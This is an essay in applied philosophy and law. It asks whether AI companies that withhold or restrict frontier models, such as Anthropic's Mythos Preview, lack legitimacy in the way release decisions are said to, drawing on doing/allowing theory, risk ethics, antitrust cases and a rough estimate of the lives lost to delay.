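# Do Private Decisions to Withhold or Restrict AI Face the Same Legitimacy Objection as Decisions to Release It?

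## The objection, and the kinds of restriction it might apply to

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access only to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their own systems.

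A restriction is a developer's choice to supply less AI than it could. Restrictions matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Critics often tell the people who run AI companies that they have no right to decide how much danger the public must live with. Someone who wanted a withheld model, or would have gained from another person's use of it, can ask what right a company has to decide how much benefit the public must live without. Whether the two complaints are the same is a question about legitimacy, the standing to make a decision that others must live with.

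### The objection to release

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in October 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. Austin (2026) replied in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice." Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who complains that about six people are determining the future of eight billion "without their consent". *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a TIME article republished by Jaano Junction, includes a similar argument from Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. He argues that no company gets to decide how much toxic pollutant it may put in drinking water, because that decision belongs to the government.

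Laid out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. By releasing a powerful model, a company exposes the public to serious risk.
2. The public did not consent to the exposure and cannot remove the people who chose it.
3. Nobody may expose others to serious risk without either their consent or some way for them to hold the decision-maker to account.
4. So the company lacks the standing to make the choice.

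Critics seldom state the third step, though the objection depends on it most. It explains why the objection still applies if the model turns out to be harmless, since the company still put other people at risk. It also explains why the objection doesn't apply to most everyday risks. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, but under rules that pedestrians can change as voters.

### The symmetry claim

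Austin's sentence applies equally to decisions to withhold AI. Nobody elected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to keep Mythos Preview from the public. The symmetry claim is that restricting AI is open to the same legitimacy objection as releasing it, because both disadvantage people who had no say. Replacing "exposes to risk" in the original objection with "deprives of benefit" gives this argument: by restricting a powerful model, a company deprives the public of a serious benefit; the public did not consent and cannot remove the people responsible; nobody may deprive others of a serious benefit without their consent or some accountability to them; so the company lacks the standing to restrict the model.

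The premise about consent and removal applies equally to decisions to restrict AI. A company that withholds a model consults the public no more than one that releases it. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, examined the rules that 30 developers impose on their users and concluded that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk, having found no evidence that it had done so. That score covers only one company, but a company that has not asked people how much risk they will accept has also not learned from them how much benefit they would give up to avoid it.

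The first premise, that the restriction costs the public something serious, holds in some cases and fails in others, and only counting will settle which. The complaint itself is certainly a live one. When OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in June 2026, the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*, told his readers that they "won't have it" and that AI had entered "undemocratic terrain". (OpenAI was acting at the US government's request, so the case is not a purely private restriction.)

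The symmetry claim depends on the remaining premise, the third, which looks far too strong in its general form. A novelist who burns a manuscript deprives readers of it, and a drug company that drops a promising compound deprives patients, yet few people would say that either needed the public's permission. Much of the trouble comes from the word "deprives". Saying that a company "deprives" people of a model suggests that they had some claim to it, which is the point in dispute, whereas saying that it "fails to supply" them suggests that they had none. Leahy's comparison shows the difficulty. He offered it in an article about restricted releases, but withholding Mythos Preview did not impose anything on people, as adding something to their water would.

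Still, the premise has some plausibility. The owner of the only well in a village could not easily defend himself by saying that he had merely declined to sell. And some critics of restriction object to the power it gives a few companies, rather than to the benefits others lose. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay in favour of open access, warns that restriction leaves the frontier to a small number of companies, and that whoever controls a powerful secret model through which people get their information "can shape what people believe". On this argument, a restriction does something to people, as a release does, so the analogy with the polluter is stronger.

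The symmetry claim is only that if the objection defeats release, it also defeats restriction. Even if correct, this would establish little. A reader who accepts it could conclude either that companies should make neither decision or that the original objection was never sound. Nor would it show that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview. A company that has trained a model must either supply it or not, so if it lacks the standing to do either, somebody else should choose.

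### Being right and having the right

Suppose a retired clerk learns that her town council is about to pay double the going rate for a new roof. She still has a working password, so she logs in and cancels the contract. She is right about the price, and the town saves the money. But she had no right to cancel the contract, and the councillors had the right to sign it even though it was a bad deal.

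The clerk had justification, meaning reasons that make a decision right on its merits whoever takes it, but she lacked legitimacy. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the philosopher A. John Simmons criticised the habit of treating an argument that a state is justified as if it also showed that the state is legitimate. A contribution to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority* makes his point about governments, saying that even if everything a state does is justified, that is not enough to make it legitimate, and that a legitimate state can still do impermissible things. Some philosophers connect the two more closely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls held that legitimate institutions may be unjust but that just ones are always legitimate.

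People arguing about AI often confuse whether a decision was good with whether the decision-maker had the right to make it. Someone who defends the withholding of Mythos Preview by pointing to the attacks it prevented may be right that it was a good decision, but has not yet answered the legitimacy objection. Similarly, a critic who estimates the cures lost to a delay has shown, at most, that the delay was a bad decision, not that it was illegitimate.

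The concept of legitimacy also may not apply to companies at all. *Legitimacy*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, treats legitimacy as the standard for governance "in all its forms", but its examples are a state, an international agency and a local municipality. A firm that sells software belongs on that list only if some of what it does amounts to governing.

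### Where standing could come from

If a company does need standing, it could come from consent, from an accountable procedure, or from good results for the people affected.

John Locke argued that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it. Consent gives AI companies little justification for either releasing a system or restricting it. Customers accept terms of service, but people endangered by a release may never have used the product, and people shut out by a restriction may have had no chance to agree to any terms.

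An accountable procedure requires less of each individual. Jean-Jacques Rousseau held that legitimacy depends on the democratic justification of laws. A looser version that might suit a company would require known rules, published reasons and somebody able to overrule the people in charge. The leading AI companies are now creating something similar, which VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, describe as a national self-governing structure. Austin identifies a body of this kind, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have modelled on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. She argues that the brokers' body works because a federal agency oversees it, and that the AI companies' body has no such overseer.

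The third source is results. Joseph Raz's account shows how results can confer legitimacy without confusing it with justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Raz, a person has authority over other people if those people are likely to do better at what they already have reason to do by following that person's directives than by judging for themselves. This test applies to the person's directives as a whole, so neither the clerk's one good call about a roof nor a laboratory's one well-judged delay is enough to pass it.

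An accountable procedure could itself decide to restrict AI. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish democratising AI use, which means letting more people use it, from democratising AI governance, which means letting more people decide about it. If the public wants some systems to stay restricted, democratic governance requires less access to them. Some polling suggests such a preference. Austin cites polls in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards are put in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slow development. This weakens the claim that restriction is inherently undemocratic. It does not authorise a particular company to restrict AI, because polls record what people prefer without appointing anyone to act for them.

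### Five kinds of restriction

The losses differ a good deal with the form that a restriction takes.

| Restriction | What the developer does | Who loses what |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Holds back a finished model for a time | Would-be users lose the benefit for as long as the delay lasts, and those who cannot wait lose it for good |
| Selective access | Gives the model, or its less restricted version, only to chosen organisations | Those left out lose the use of it, and may lose ground to those let in |
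| Refusals | Trains or filters the model to turn down certain requests | People with a harmless reason for asking lose the answer |
| Limits on use | Forbids certain purposes by contract | People whose purpose is on the list lose a use that may be perfectly lawful |
| Strict thresholds | Sets a low level of dangerous ability as the trigger for stronger safeguards or a halt | Future users lose models that arrive late, arrive weakened or never arrive |

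Delay includes staged release, in which a developer releases a model in steps, each to more people or in a larger version. Seger and colleagues note that the pauses between steps let the developer study misuse and give society time to adapt. The release of Mythos Preview combined delay for most people with selective access for a few.

Refusals and limits on use are easy to confuse. Klyman distinguishes acceptable use policies, which bind the user, from model behaviour policies, which shape what the model will do. Across 30 developers, he counted 127 distinct prohibited uses. Twenty-six policies banned harassment, but nine restricted political content and eight restricted medical advice, and people may well have good reasons to ask for either. Some developers also use these policies to keep competitors off their models, which has nothing to do with protecting the public. As an example of refusals,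 TIME describes chatbots that decline to say which mutations make the COVID virus more transmissible. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, called this frustrating for researchers but the right thing to do.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such thresholds as the usual way frontier developers express how much risk they will accept. A threshold determines what the developer must do but, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes, little about who may then obtain the capability, so it affects the public only through the delay, refusals or selective access it triggers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry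 cannot be left to set risk tolerances alone, because the appetite for risk varies so much between sectors, institutions and countries. That paper is concerned with catastrophe, but its reasoning also counts against a company privately choosing a very strict threshold.

### What a company can take back

How much control a developer keeps depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on computers that the developer or its partners operate, and users send it requests through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The researcher Irene Solaiman's framework has six levels, from total secrecy to full openness, and she sees a tension between concentrating power and mitigating risk along the whole range.

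Only hosted access can be withdrawn. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* complains that the operator of a hosted service can monitor use, impose restrictions, raise prices or cut people off. OpenAI cited similar control as a reason for hosting GPT-3 in 2020, saying it could respond to misuse more easily and broaden access over time. A developer that releases a model's weights can still attach a licence, and 12 of Klyman's 30 developers had use policies even though they released the weights of their main models. But the developer cannot switch off the copies people hold, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that models running on a user's own hardware are hard or impossible to monitor. Giving the weights only to selected people is not much safer. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to academic researchers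 and others case by case, and Seger and colleagues report that they leaked onto a file-sharing network a week later.

Releasing a model's weights does not let everyone use it, either. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. For most people, a cheap hosted service that refuses some requests may be more useful than a free download they cannot run.

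### The order of questions

A regulator, board member or journalist who has to judge a restriction can save effort by taking the questions in this order:

1. Does the restriction govern other people? If the company is merely declining to sell something, its standing is not in doubt and only the wisdom of the choice is left to discuss.
2. What does it cost, and whom? A trivial loss gives nobody much of a grievance.
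3. Can the harms be undone? A late model can still arrive, but nobody can recall downloaded weights or treat a patient who died waiting.
4. Does it bind anyone else? If a rival will supply the same thing next month, the restriction takes little from the public and also protects it very little.
5. Who is let in? A company that admits some and excludes others hands out advantages, and has to say how it chose.
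6. How does the company apply its limits? A sensible rule can still turn away the wrong people.
7. Is the reasoning open to challenge? A company's account of its own motives is worth more when somebody outside can test it and force a change.

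## Is the company declining to supply something, or governing other people?

The main argument against the symmetry claim is that release imposes a risk on people who never dealt with the company, whereas withholding leaves them where they were, and nobody owes the public a product. Suppose a developer releases a model that finds software flaws as well as Claude Mythos Preview does. Somebody may use it to break into the pumps of a small water utility that has never bought anything from an AI company. The utility didn't agree to this and can do little about it. If the developer keeps the model to itself, the risk to the pumps doesn't change.

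A defender of the symmetry claim can reply that the utility might have used the model to find and fix its own flaws. That is true, but missing a chance to become safer is a different complaint from being made less safe than before. Much of the dispute is about whether and when this difference matters.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers accept the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. Fiona Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, defends the doctrine with a pair of cases. In both, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital. In the first, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could block it with his car, but then he would not reach the hospital, so he drives on and Victor dies. In the second, the boulder is blocking Bob's road. He pushes it aside, and it rolls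 downhill and kills Victor. The stakes are the same, yet most people think Bob may drive on but may not push the boulder.

Woollard argues that a person does harm if a fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence of events that leads to it, and allows harm if his behaviour is only a background condition. Bob's push is part of the sequence, while the absence of his car is background, just as the absence of a wall would be. A person can also act and still only allow harm. If Bob's own car already stands in the boulder's path and he drives it away, Woollard says that he has only allowed the harm, because he has only stopped his own property from protecting Victor. If he drives Victor's car away, he does harm.

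On this account, a company that withholds a model it trained and runs on its own computers resembles Bob with his own car. If an attack succeeds that the model would have prevented, the company has allowed the harm. Making the decision deliberately and announcing it to the press does not change this.

Woollard thinks the distinction matters because nothing would really belong to anyone without it. If other people may use my car whenever that would be for the best, it is common property. The argument is most convincing for a person's body, and a corporation's frontier model is very different from a body. Someone could think that no one else has a claim to her kidneys and still think that a legislature may make a company share its software. Woollard also accepts that others may sometimes override an owner's authority over what belongs to her, so the argument supports only a presumption that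 the company may keep its model to itself.

The doctrine is also hard to apply to releases. Woollard notes that we do not usually say someone has done harm if the harm came about wholly through another person's independent will. Much of what people fear from a release fits this description, as when a developer publishes a model and a stranger decides to attack the pumps. Such a release is not a plain instance of doing harm, so the doctrine alone cannot show that releasing is worse than withholding. The difficulty shrinks if the model acts with little human direction, but even then the answer is unsettled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Woollard has since argued that how the distinction applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on norms that do not yet exist.

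### The right against imposed risk

Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) offers a firmer basis for the asymmetry because it considers exposure to risk itself, whether or not harm follows. Hansson proposes that each person has a prima facie right (one that holds unless something overrides it) that others not expose her to a risk of damage to her health or property. Almost everything people do puts others at some risk, so the question is what overrides this right.

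Hansson concludes that nobody may expose a person to a risk unless the exposure is part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage. He reaches this rule by finding problems with simpler ones. If a greater benefit to anybody were enough to justify a risk, we could endanger one person merely to enrich another. But if the greater benefit had to go to the exposed person, she could forbid strangers to drive in her town. Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. You may endanger me by driving because I may endanger you in the same way, and I may live near a factory whose products I never buy if somebody else lives near the factory that supplies me. He adds the requirement of equity because a society could otherwise exchange risks while giving all the dangerous work to a lower class that gained only slightly from the arrangement.

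The usual rule in risk analysis is that a risk is acceptable if total benefits exceed total risks. Hansson shows what this can require with a gas leak at a chemical factory. Sending in the only competent repairman carries a 0.9 chance of killing him. Venting the gas gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 chance of dying, which comes to ten expected deaths. The totals favour sending the repairman, but Hansson argues that a rational person may refuse to do that to him. Similarly, a company that releases a dangerous model has to explain why it may expose the utility's customers in particular, and a large total benefit to everyone else is not enough of an explanation. (Hansson leaves open whether raising the probability of a harm is enough to count as "risking" it, so the problem of the intervening attacker has not gone away entirely.)

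Hansson proposes no matching right to receive whatever benefits a company could supply, though the company may still have a good moral reason to supply them. In *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Woollard says that she has a moral reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, but that nobody is entitled to demand that she justify not running it. So the good that a withheld model would do gives the company a reason to release it, but does not by itself entitle anyone to an explanation.

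Hansson's final rule, however, does give people who are denied access to a model grounds to object. It entitles those who bear risks to a fair share of the benefits that the risk-taking produces. Suppose that AI development as a whole makes attacks on water utilities more likely, and that only large firms get the models that help with defence. A water utility without access then bears the risk without its share of the benefit, and it can object on the same theory that supports the objection to release. But its claim is to fair treatment, which a company might provide by repairing software the utility uses, without handing over the model.

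### If the baseline carries no weight

Accelerationists, who hold that slowing AI loses more lives and welfare than it saves, can answer that a patient's death while waiting for a treatment is as bad as a death caused by a misused model. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they hold that the difference between doing and allowing has no moral weight in itself. Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death*, maintains that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. In his best-known example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

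Warren Quinn replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that the doctrine concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and that two unjustified acts can be equally bad. The police can more easily justify entering your home than your neighbours can, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's. So a company that withheld a medical model out of spite might behave as badly as one that released a dangerous model out of greed, even if releasing takes more to justify.

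Jeff McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) is more troubling for defenders of the distinction, because McMahan did much to work out how it applies and still ended up doubtful. He warns that the intuitions behind it may be less well grounded than one would wish. In a passage reproduced in *doing and allowing*, a collection of quotations, he imagines a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on that one occasion could matter more than all the extra life that will be lost.

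The choice of baseline is also easy to manipulate. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the first plan as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When they described the same plan by saying that 400 people would die, 22% chose it. People seem to mind a loss more than a missed gain, and wording can make the same outcome look like either. "Anthropic took Mythos away from the public" and "Anthropic did not add Mythos to what the public has" describe the same event. Frances Kamm replies that the doctrine does not rest on this effect. Her baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, and it is fairly clear that an unreleased model would stay on the company's servers.

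Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that a strong version of the doctrine's rule against doing harm would push us towards doing as little as possible, because anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. A developer that took such a rule literally would never release anything. Charlotte Unruh answers that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the behaviour, judged beforehand, raises somebody's risk. On her view a developer could release a spelling checker, but it would remain unclear whether the developer could release a model that makes some people safer and others less safe.

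If the consequentialists are right, the losses from withholding deserve the same weight as the harms from releasing. But that concerns whether the decision is good, and it does not support the symmetry claim. On their view, who decides matters only so far as it affects the results, so "nobody elected you" is a weak objection to either decision. An accelerationist who adopts this view can call a delay a terrible mistake, but he gives up most of his grounds for saying that the company had no right to delay.

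### Power over people who need what you have

Theories of power give the symmetry claim better support. Philip Pettit, the leading modern defender of republican freedom, holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. The standard example is a slave whose kind master may leave her alone for years, but who still lives by his permission. Applied to AI, the complaint is that people increasingly run their businesses and studies on systems that a few companies can restrict whenever they like.

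On Pettit's view, a company that supplies everybody generously today but could cut anyone off tomorrow already has objectionable power. Withholding a new model adds little to that power unless people need the model, while releasing one on the company's own servers may add a great deal, because people will come to rely on it. Releasing the weights would reduce the company's hold over users, but the company would also lose control over misuse. Pettit's objection is therefore to unchecked discretion over people who cannot easily leave, rather than to restriction as such, and a company can have that discretion whether it restricts its models or releases them.

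Seth Lazar applies a similar thought directly to computing. He argues that those who exercise power through automated systems must justify what they use it for, how they use it, and why they should be the ones to hold it. Only the last of these concerns standing, so good aims and careful methods still leave it unanswered. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, draws on Lazar in discussing the written principles on which Anthropic trains its models, which the company calls a constitution. Abiri argues that by choosing these principles itself the company is in effect asking to be trusted with political choices on the public's behalf. He wants the public to draft them instead. (He often means by legitimacy the widespread belief that power is rightful, which a company could in principle win by good publicity.)

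Abiri's argument is strongest against refusals and limits on use. Millions of people ask questions of the same deployed model, and the company's rules determine what answers each of them gets, which looks much like regulation. His argument gives much less reason to object to a delayed release, because the company's rules do not govern anyone's conversations with a model that nobody outside the company has used.

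### Four cases in which refusing can be power

The first case is a bottleneck, such as a village's only well. Being the best supplier is not enough, just as the best surgeon in a city does not govern its patients by retiring. If people the company turns away get the job done with a rival's model or a consultant, there was no bottleneck. If they go without, it matters how long the gap will last, since a three-month wait may be harmless for a marketing firm but critical for a hospital under attack. It also matters whether the company helped create the shortage, for instance by barring competitors from using its models or, as Klyman found in some policies, barring specific industries.

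Dependence can be hard to judge. McMahan asks whether the person who removes a protection provided it, whether it can continue without him, and whether it has begun to work. If a firefighter puts a self-standing net under a man who has jumped from a burning building, and the man's enemy pulls it away, the enemy kills him. But if your accountant is about to give a tenth of your income to a starving village by mistake, and you ring to stop him, you only allow the villagers to die, because the money was yours and had not yet reached them. Woollard goes further, saying that even if the interest on your account had fed the village for over a year, taking the money out would still only be allowing harm, since the villagers were living on resources that belonged to you.

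On both McMahan's account and Woollard's, dependence alone does not turn a withdrawal into a harm. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers whenever anyone uses it, so a company that switches it off has stopped helping, however many people relied on it. By contrast, a developer that remotely disabled copies on its customers' own machines would be removing something that belongs to them, like someone driving away Victor's car. Some philosophers place removing a barrier to harm in a category between doing harm and letting it happen. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland hold that a person must sacrifice more to avoid removing such a barrier than to avoid letting harm happen, but less than to avoid doing harm.

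Customers have a stronger complaint when the company encouraged them to rely on its model. If the man had been safe on a ledge and jumped only because the firefighter shouted that he had a net, the firefighter could not defend taking the net away by saying that he owned it. Likewise, a clinic that dismissed its typists because a developer promoted its dictation model as a replacement may be worse off after a withdrawal than if the model had never existed. The evidence would be what the company told its customers, what alternatives they gave up as a result, and how the notice period compares with the time it takes to switch. If switching takes six months and the company gives one month's notice, the company leaves the clinic worse off for five months.

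A promise of access gives people a claim to something the company was otherwise free to keep. The promise must be a definite commitment to identifiable people, on which they could reasonably rely. A contract counts, and a published release date might. OpenAI's remark about broadening access to GPT-3 is too vague to count, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview with no plan for general release. A company that breaks such a promise wrongs the people who received it, but does not thereby govern them, just as a builder who fails to finish a family's kitchen does not govern the family.

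In the last case, the supplier chooses among those who want access. Refusing everyone leaves their relative positions unchanged, but a company that gives one bank a powerful tool and refuses its competitor changes the competitor's position, even though it takes nothing from it. Assessing such a choice requires the list of those admitted, the criteria used to select them, and some evidence that those left out compete with them or face the same danger. Project Glasswing raises this problem because Anthropic chose its partners. The more those excluded lose by the choice, the less plausible it is to say that the company only kept its property to itself.

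### When a refusal becomes the law's business

American antitrust law starts from a company's freedom to refuse to deal with others. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), an AT&T customer complained that Verizon, which owned New York's local telephone network, had handled rivals' orders badly to keep its own customers from leaving. A 1996 statute required Verizon to share its network, and Verizon had already paid $3 million to the Treasury and incurred a $10 million liability to competitors for failing to do so properly. The Court held that breaching this duty did not violate antitrust law. It reasoned that firms generally have no duty to help competitors, that a monopoly is lawful in itself, and that the chance to charge monopoly prices for a time encourages firms to take risks.

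The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1985. The company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint lift ticket that it had long sold with the owner of the fourth. It offered no efficiency reason, and the evidence showed that it aimed to reduce competition by harming its smaller rival. In *Trinko*, the Court placed this case at or near the outer limit of liability. The ski company had ended a voluntary arrangement, turned down its rival's offer to buy tickets at the full retail price, and refused to supply that rival with something it already sold to the public. Verizon had done none of these things.

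Collins (2014), in teaching notes for Yale Law School, adds that a discriminatory refusal is "perhaps" another exception. Some lower courts also recognised a duty to share "essential facilities" that rivals cannot do without. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether this doctrine was sound, because the doctrine could not apply where a statute already guaranteed access.

These cases do not help a member of the public who simply wants an unreleased model. A plaintiff must show monopoly power in some market, which is difficult while several companies sell frontier models, and conduct that harms competition. A business that had bought access for years would be closer to *Aspen*, especially if the developer cut it off to favour its own product. But a developer with a documented safety reason could offer a justification, which the ski company did not. In *Trinko*, the Court also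 thought antitrust would add little because two regulators were already supervising Verizon and had acted on the complaints. That reason for leaving a refusal alone does not apply to AI companies where no regulator oversees access to their technology.

Patent law lets governments intervene more readily. Article 31 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, governs compulsory licences, by which a state lets someone use a patented invention without the owner's consent. The state must consider each case on its merits, and the applicant must normally have tried for a reasonable period to get a licence on reasonable commercial terms. A government may waive the negotiation requirement in a national emergency, for public non-commercial use, or to remedy conduct it has found anti-competitive. A licence doesn't require an emergency, though people often assume it does.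 It must be non-exclusive and limited to its purpose, the owner must receive adequate payment, and an independent body must be able to review the decision.

The comparison with patents supports critics of restriction less than they might hope. A patent owner who refuses a licence is using the state's power to stop others from making something they could otherwise make, which already looks like governing. A developer that keeps its model secret doesn't stop anyone from training another. A compulsory licence also gives permission to use an invention that the patent has already described, whereas a comparable order against an AI company would have to make it hand over the weights or run the model for other people. The procedure for compulsory licensing does carry over to AI. Those seeking access would first ask the owner, show the need and pay, and somebody independent would check.

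### Telling forbearance from gatekeeping

A company that merely declines to supply something leaves people with what they had and with other ways to get what they need. It becomes a gatekeeper when it controls, at its own discretion, something that people seriously need and cannot reasonably get elsewhere. We can tell the two apart in three steps, starting with a particular person who objects, because "the public" is too varied to have a single position.

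1. Compare her position with the one she was in before the company built the model. If she is worse off because the company encouraged her to rely on it, or strengthened a competitor against her, the company has exercised power over her and cannot plead that it merely declined to supply.
2. If she is no worse off, find out whether she can get something that does the same job elsewhere before her need passes. If she can, this is forbearance.
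3. If she cannot, ask how serious the need is and whether anyone can overrule the company. Where the need is serious and nobody can, the company is a gatekeeper and needs standing for what it does.

The first step compares her position with what it was before the model existed. It would be a mistake to compare it with a world in which the company had never existed, where its researchers and chips might have produced the same model for somebody more generous. An example from Shelly Kagan shows why. A king refuses food to his younger brother, who starves. If the king had never been born, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, but the king has still only let him die rather than killed him.

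It also helps to identify who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides, the three roles distinguished in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018). One person may hold all three. When a company releases a dangerous model for profit, it decides and benefits while strangers bear the risk. When it withholds the model from everyone, it gives up its own revenue too. When it gives only some people access, those who decide, those who benefit and those still exposed may be three different groups, and that arrangement needs the closest scrutiny.

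A hobbyist who wants to try Mythos Preview is no worse off than before and can do nearly everything a hobbyist wants with other models, so Anthropic is only declining to supply him with something. The clinic that lost its dictation service has a complaint at the first step, because it is worse off than before. The water utility lies in between. The restriction has not made the utility worse off, and it may benefit if Anthropic's partners repair software it uses. But its need is serious, and if no other tool or consultant can find the same flaws in time, Anthropic is acting as its gatekeeper. The utility can then fairly ask why it was left out and who could change that decision. Anthropic might satisfy it without handing over the model, by having a partner scan the utility's systems and report the flaws.

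## Counting what the public loses when AI is withheld

Whether a company that withholds a model is acting as a gatekeeper depends partly on how badly people need the model. No one's need is more serious than that of patients who will die without a treatment that doesn't exist yet, and people who want AI to move faster usually cite these patients. Delaying a model that could help find the treatment may delay the treatment too, and some people would then die who would otherwise have lived. Anyone judging a delay needs at least a rough idea of whether it would lead to a handful of deaths or hundreds of thousands.

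### The case for speed

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) put the argument most bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that AI could fix "scores of common causes of death", from car crashes to pandemics, that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that letting people die for lack of it is "a form of murder". He directs the murder charge at whoever prevents an AI from existing, which fits a government that bans a technology better than a company that keeps a finished model on its own servers. On Woollard's account, the company only allows the deaths. But the number of deaths can still be a concern even if withholding the model isn't murder.

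Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates. If that held for a frontier model, a company that gave up $1 billion by withholding it would cost everyone else about $49 billion. Nordhaus was averaging over decades of American innovation, so we can infer little about any one model from his figure, and Andreessen leaves out harm to bystanders when he uses it. Still, the figure is a good reason not to measure everyone else's loss by the company's lost revenue.

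Followers of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022, made the broader argument that the growth of intelligence and energy use is good in itself, and that trying to hold it back is futile and dangerous. By 2025, people in government were also arguing for speed, on more practical grounds. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, though he was more concerned with jobs and American leadership than with patients.

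The most careful recent version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is better known for warning about AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Waiting isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years or so. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching increases life expectancy whenever

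(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Almost all of this tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Bostrom also counts only the interests of people who already exist. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives great weight to the future that extinction would destroy, and argues for developing AI slowly until the risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% per century.

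Besides the 97% figure, Bostrom's paper includes models in which safety research reduces the risk over time. Many of these favour developing the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. He argues that researchers can learn most about making a system safe once they have the system itself to study. A company that finishes a model and holds it back for six weeks is doing something similar on a small scale. Bostrom does not recommend any policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work to less scrupulous developers. But his paper gives little support to the idea that withholding a finished model must be a mistake.

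When Andreessen's manifesto appeared, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Few people were, but the question has become harder to dismiss, because a company that slows the development of a general-purpose model slows it for biologists as well as hackers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for this kind of slowing and openly acknowledges the harm it could do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before there was a cure, and that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". He also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Some people even count Amodei as an accelerationist. Olle Häggström applies the label to one of Amodei's papers and one of Bostrom's, and calls the position abhorrent. So the two sides largely agree that delay can lead to deaths, but disagree about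 how many and about what the delay would achieve.

### A worked estimate

We can estimate the deaths due to a delayed release by multiplying four numbers:

1. the number of people who die each day;
2. the share of those deaths that AI might eventually prevent;
3. the length of the delay in days;
4. the fraction of the delay that reaches patients.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts deaths at about 62 million a year. Dividing by 365 gives just under 170,000 a day, so Bostrom's figure is right. For the second number, take 10%, which is a guess. Let the delay be six weeks, or 42 days, and suppose that 5% of it reaches patients. Then

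170,000 × 0.10 × 42 × 0.05 = 35,700 deaths.

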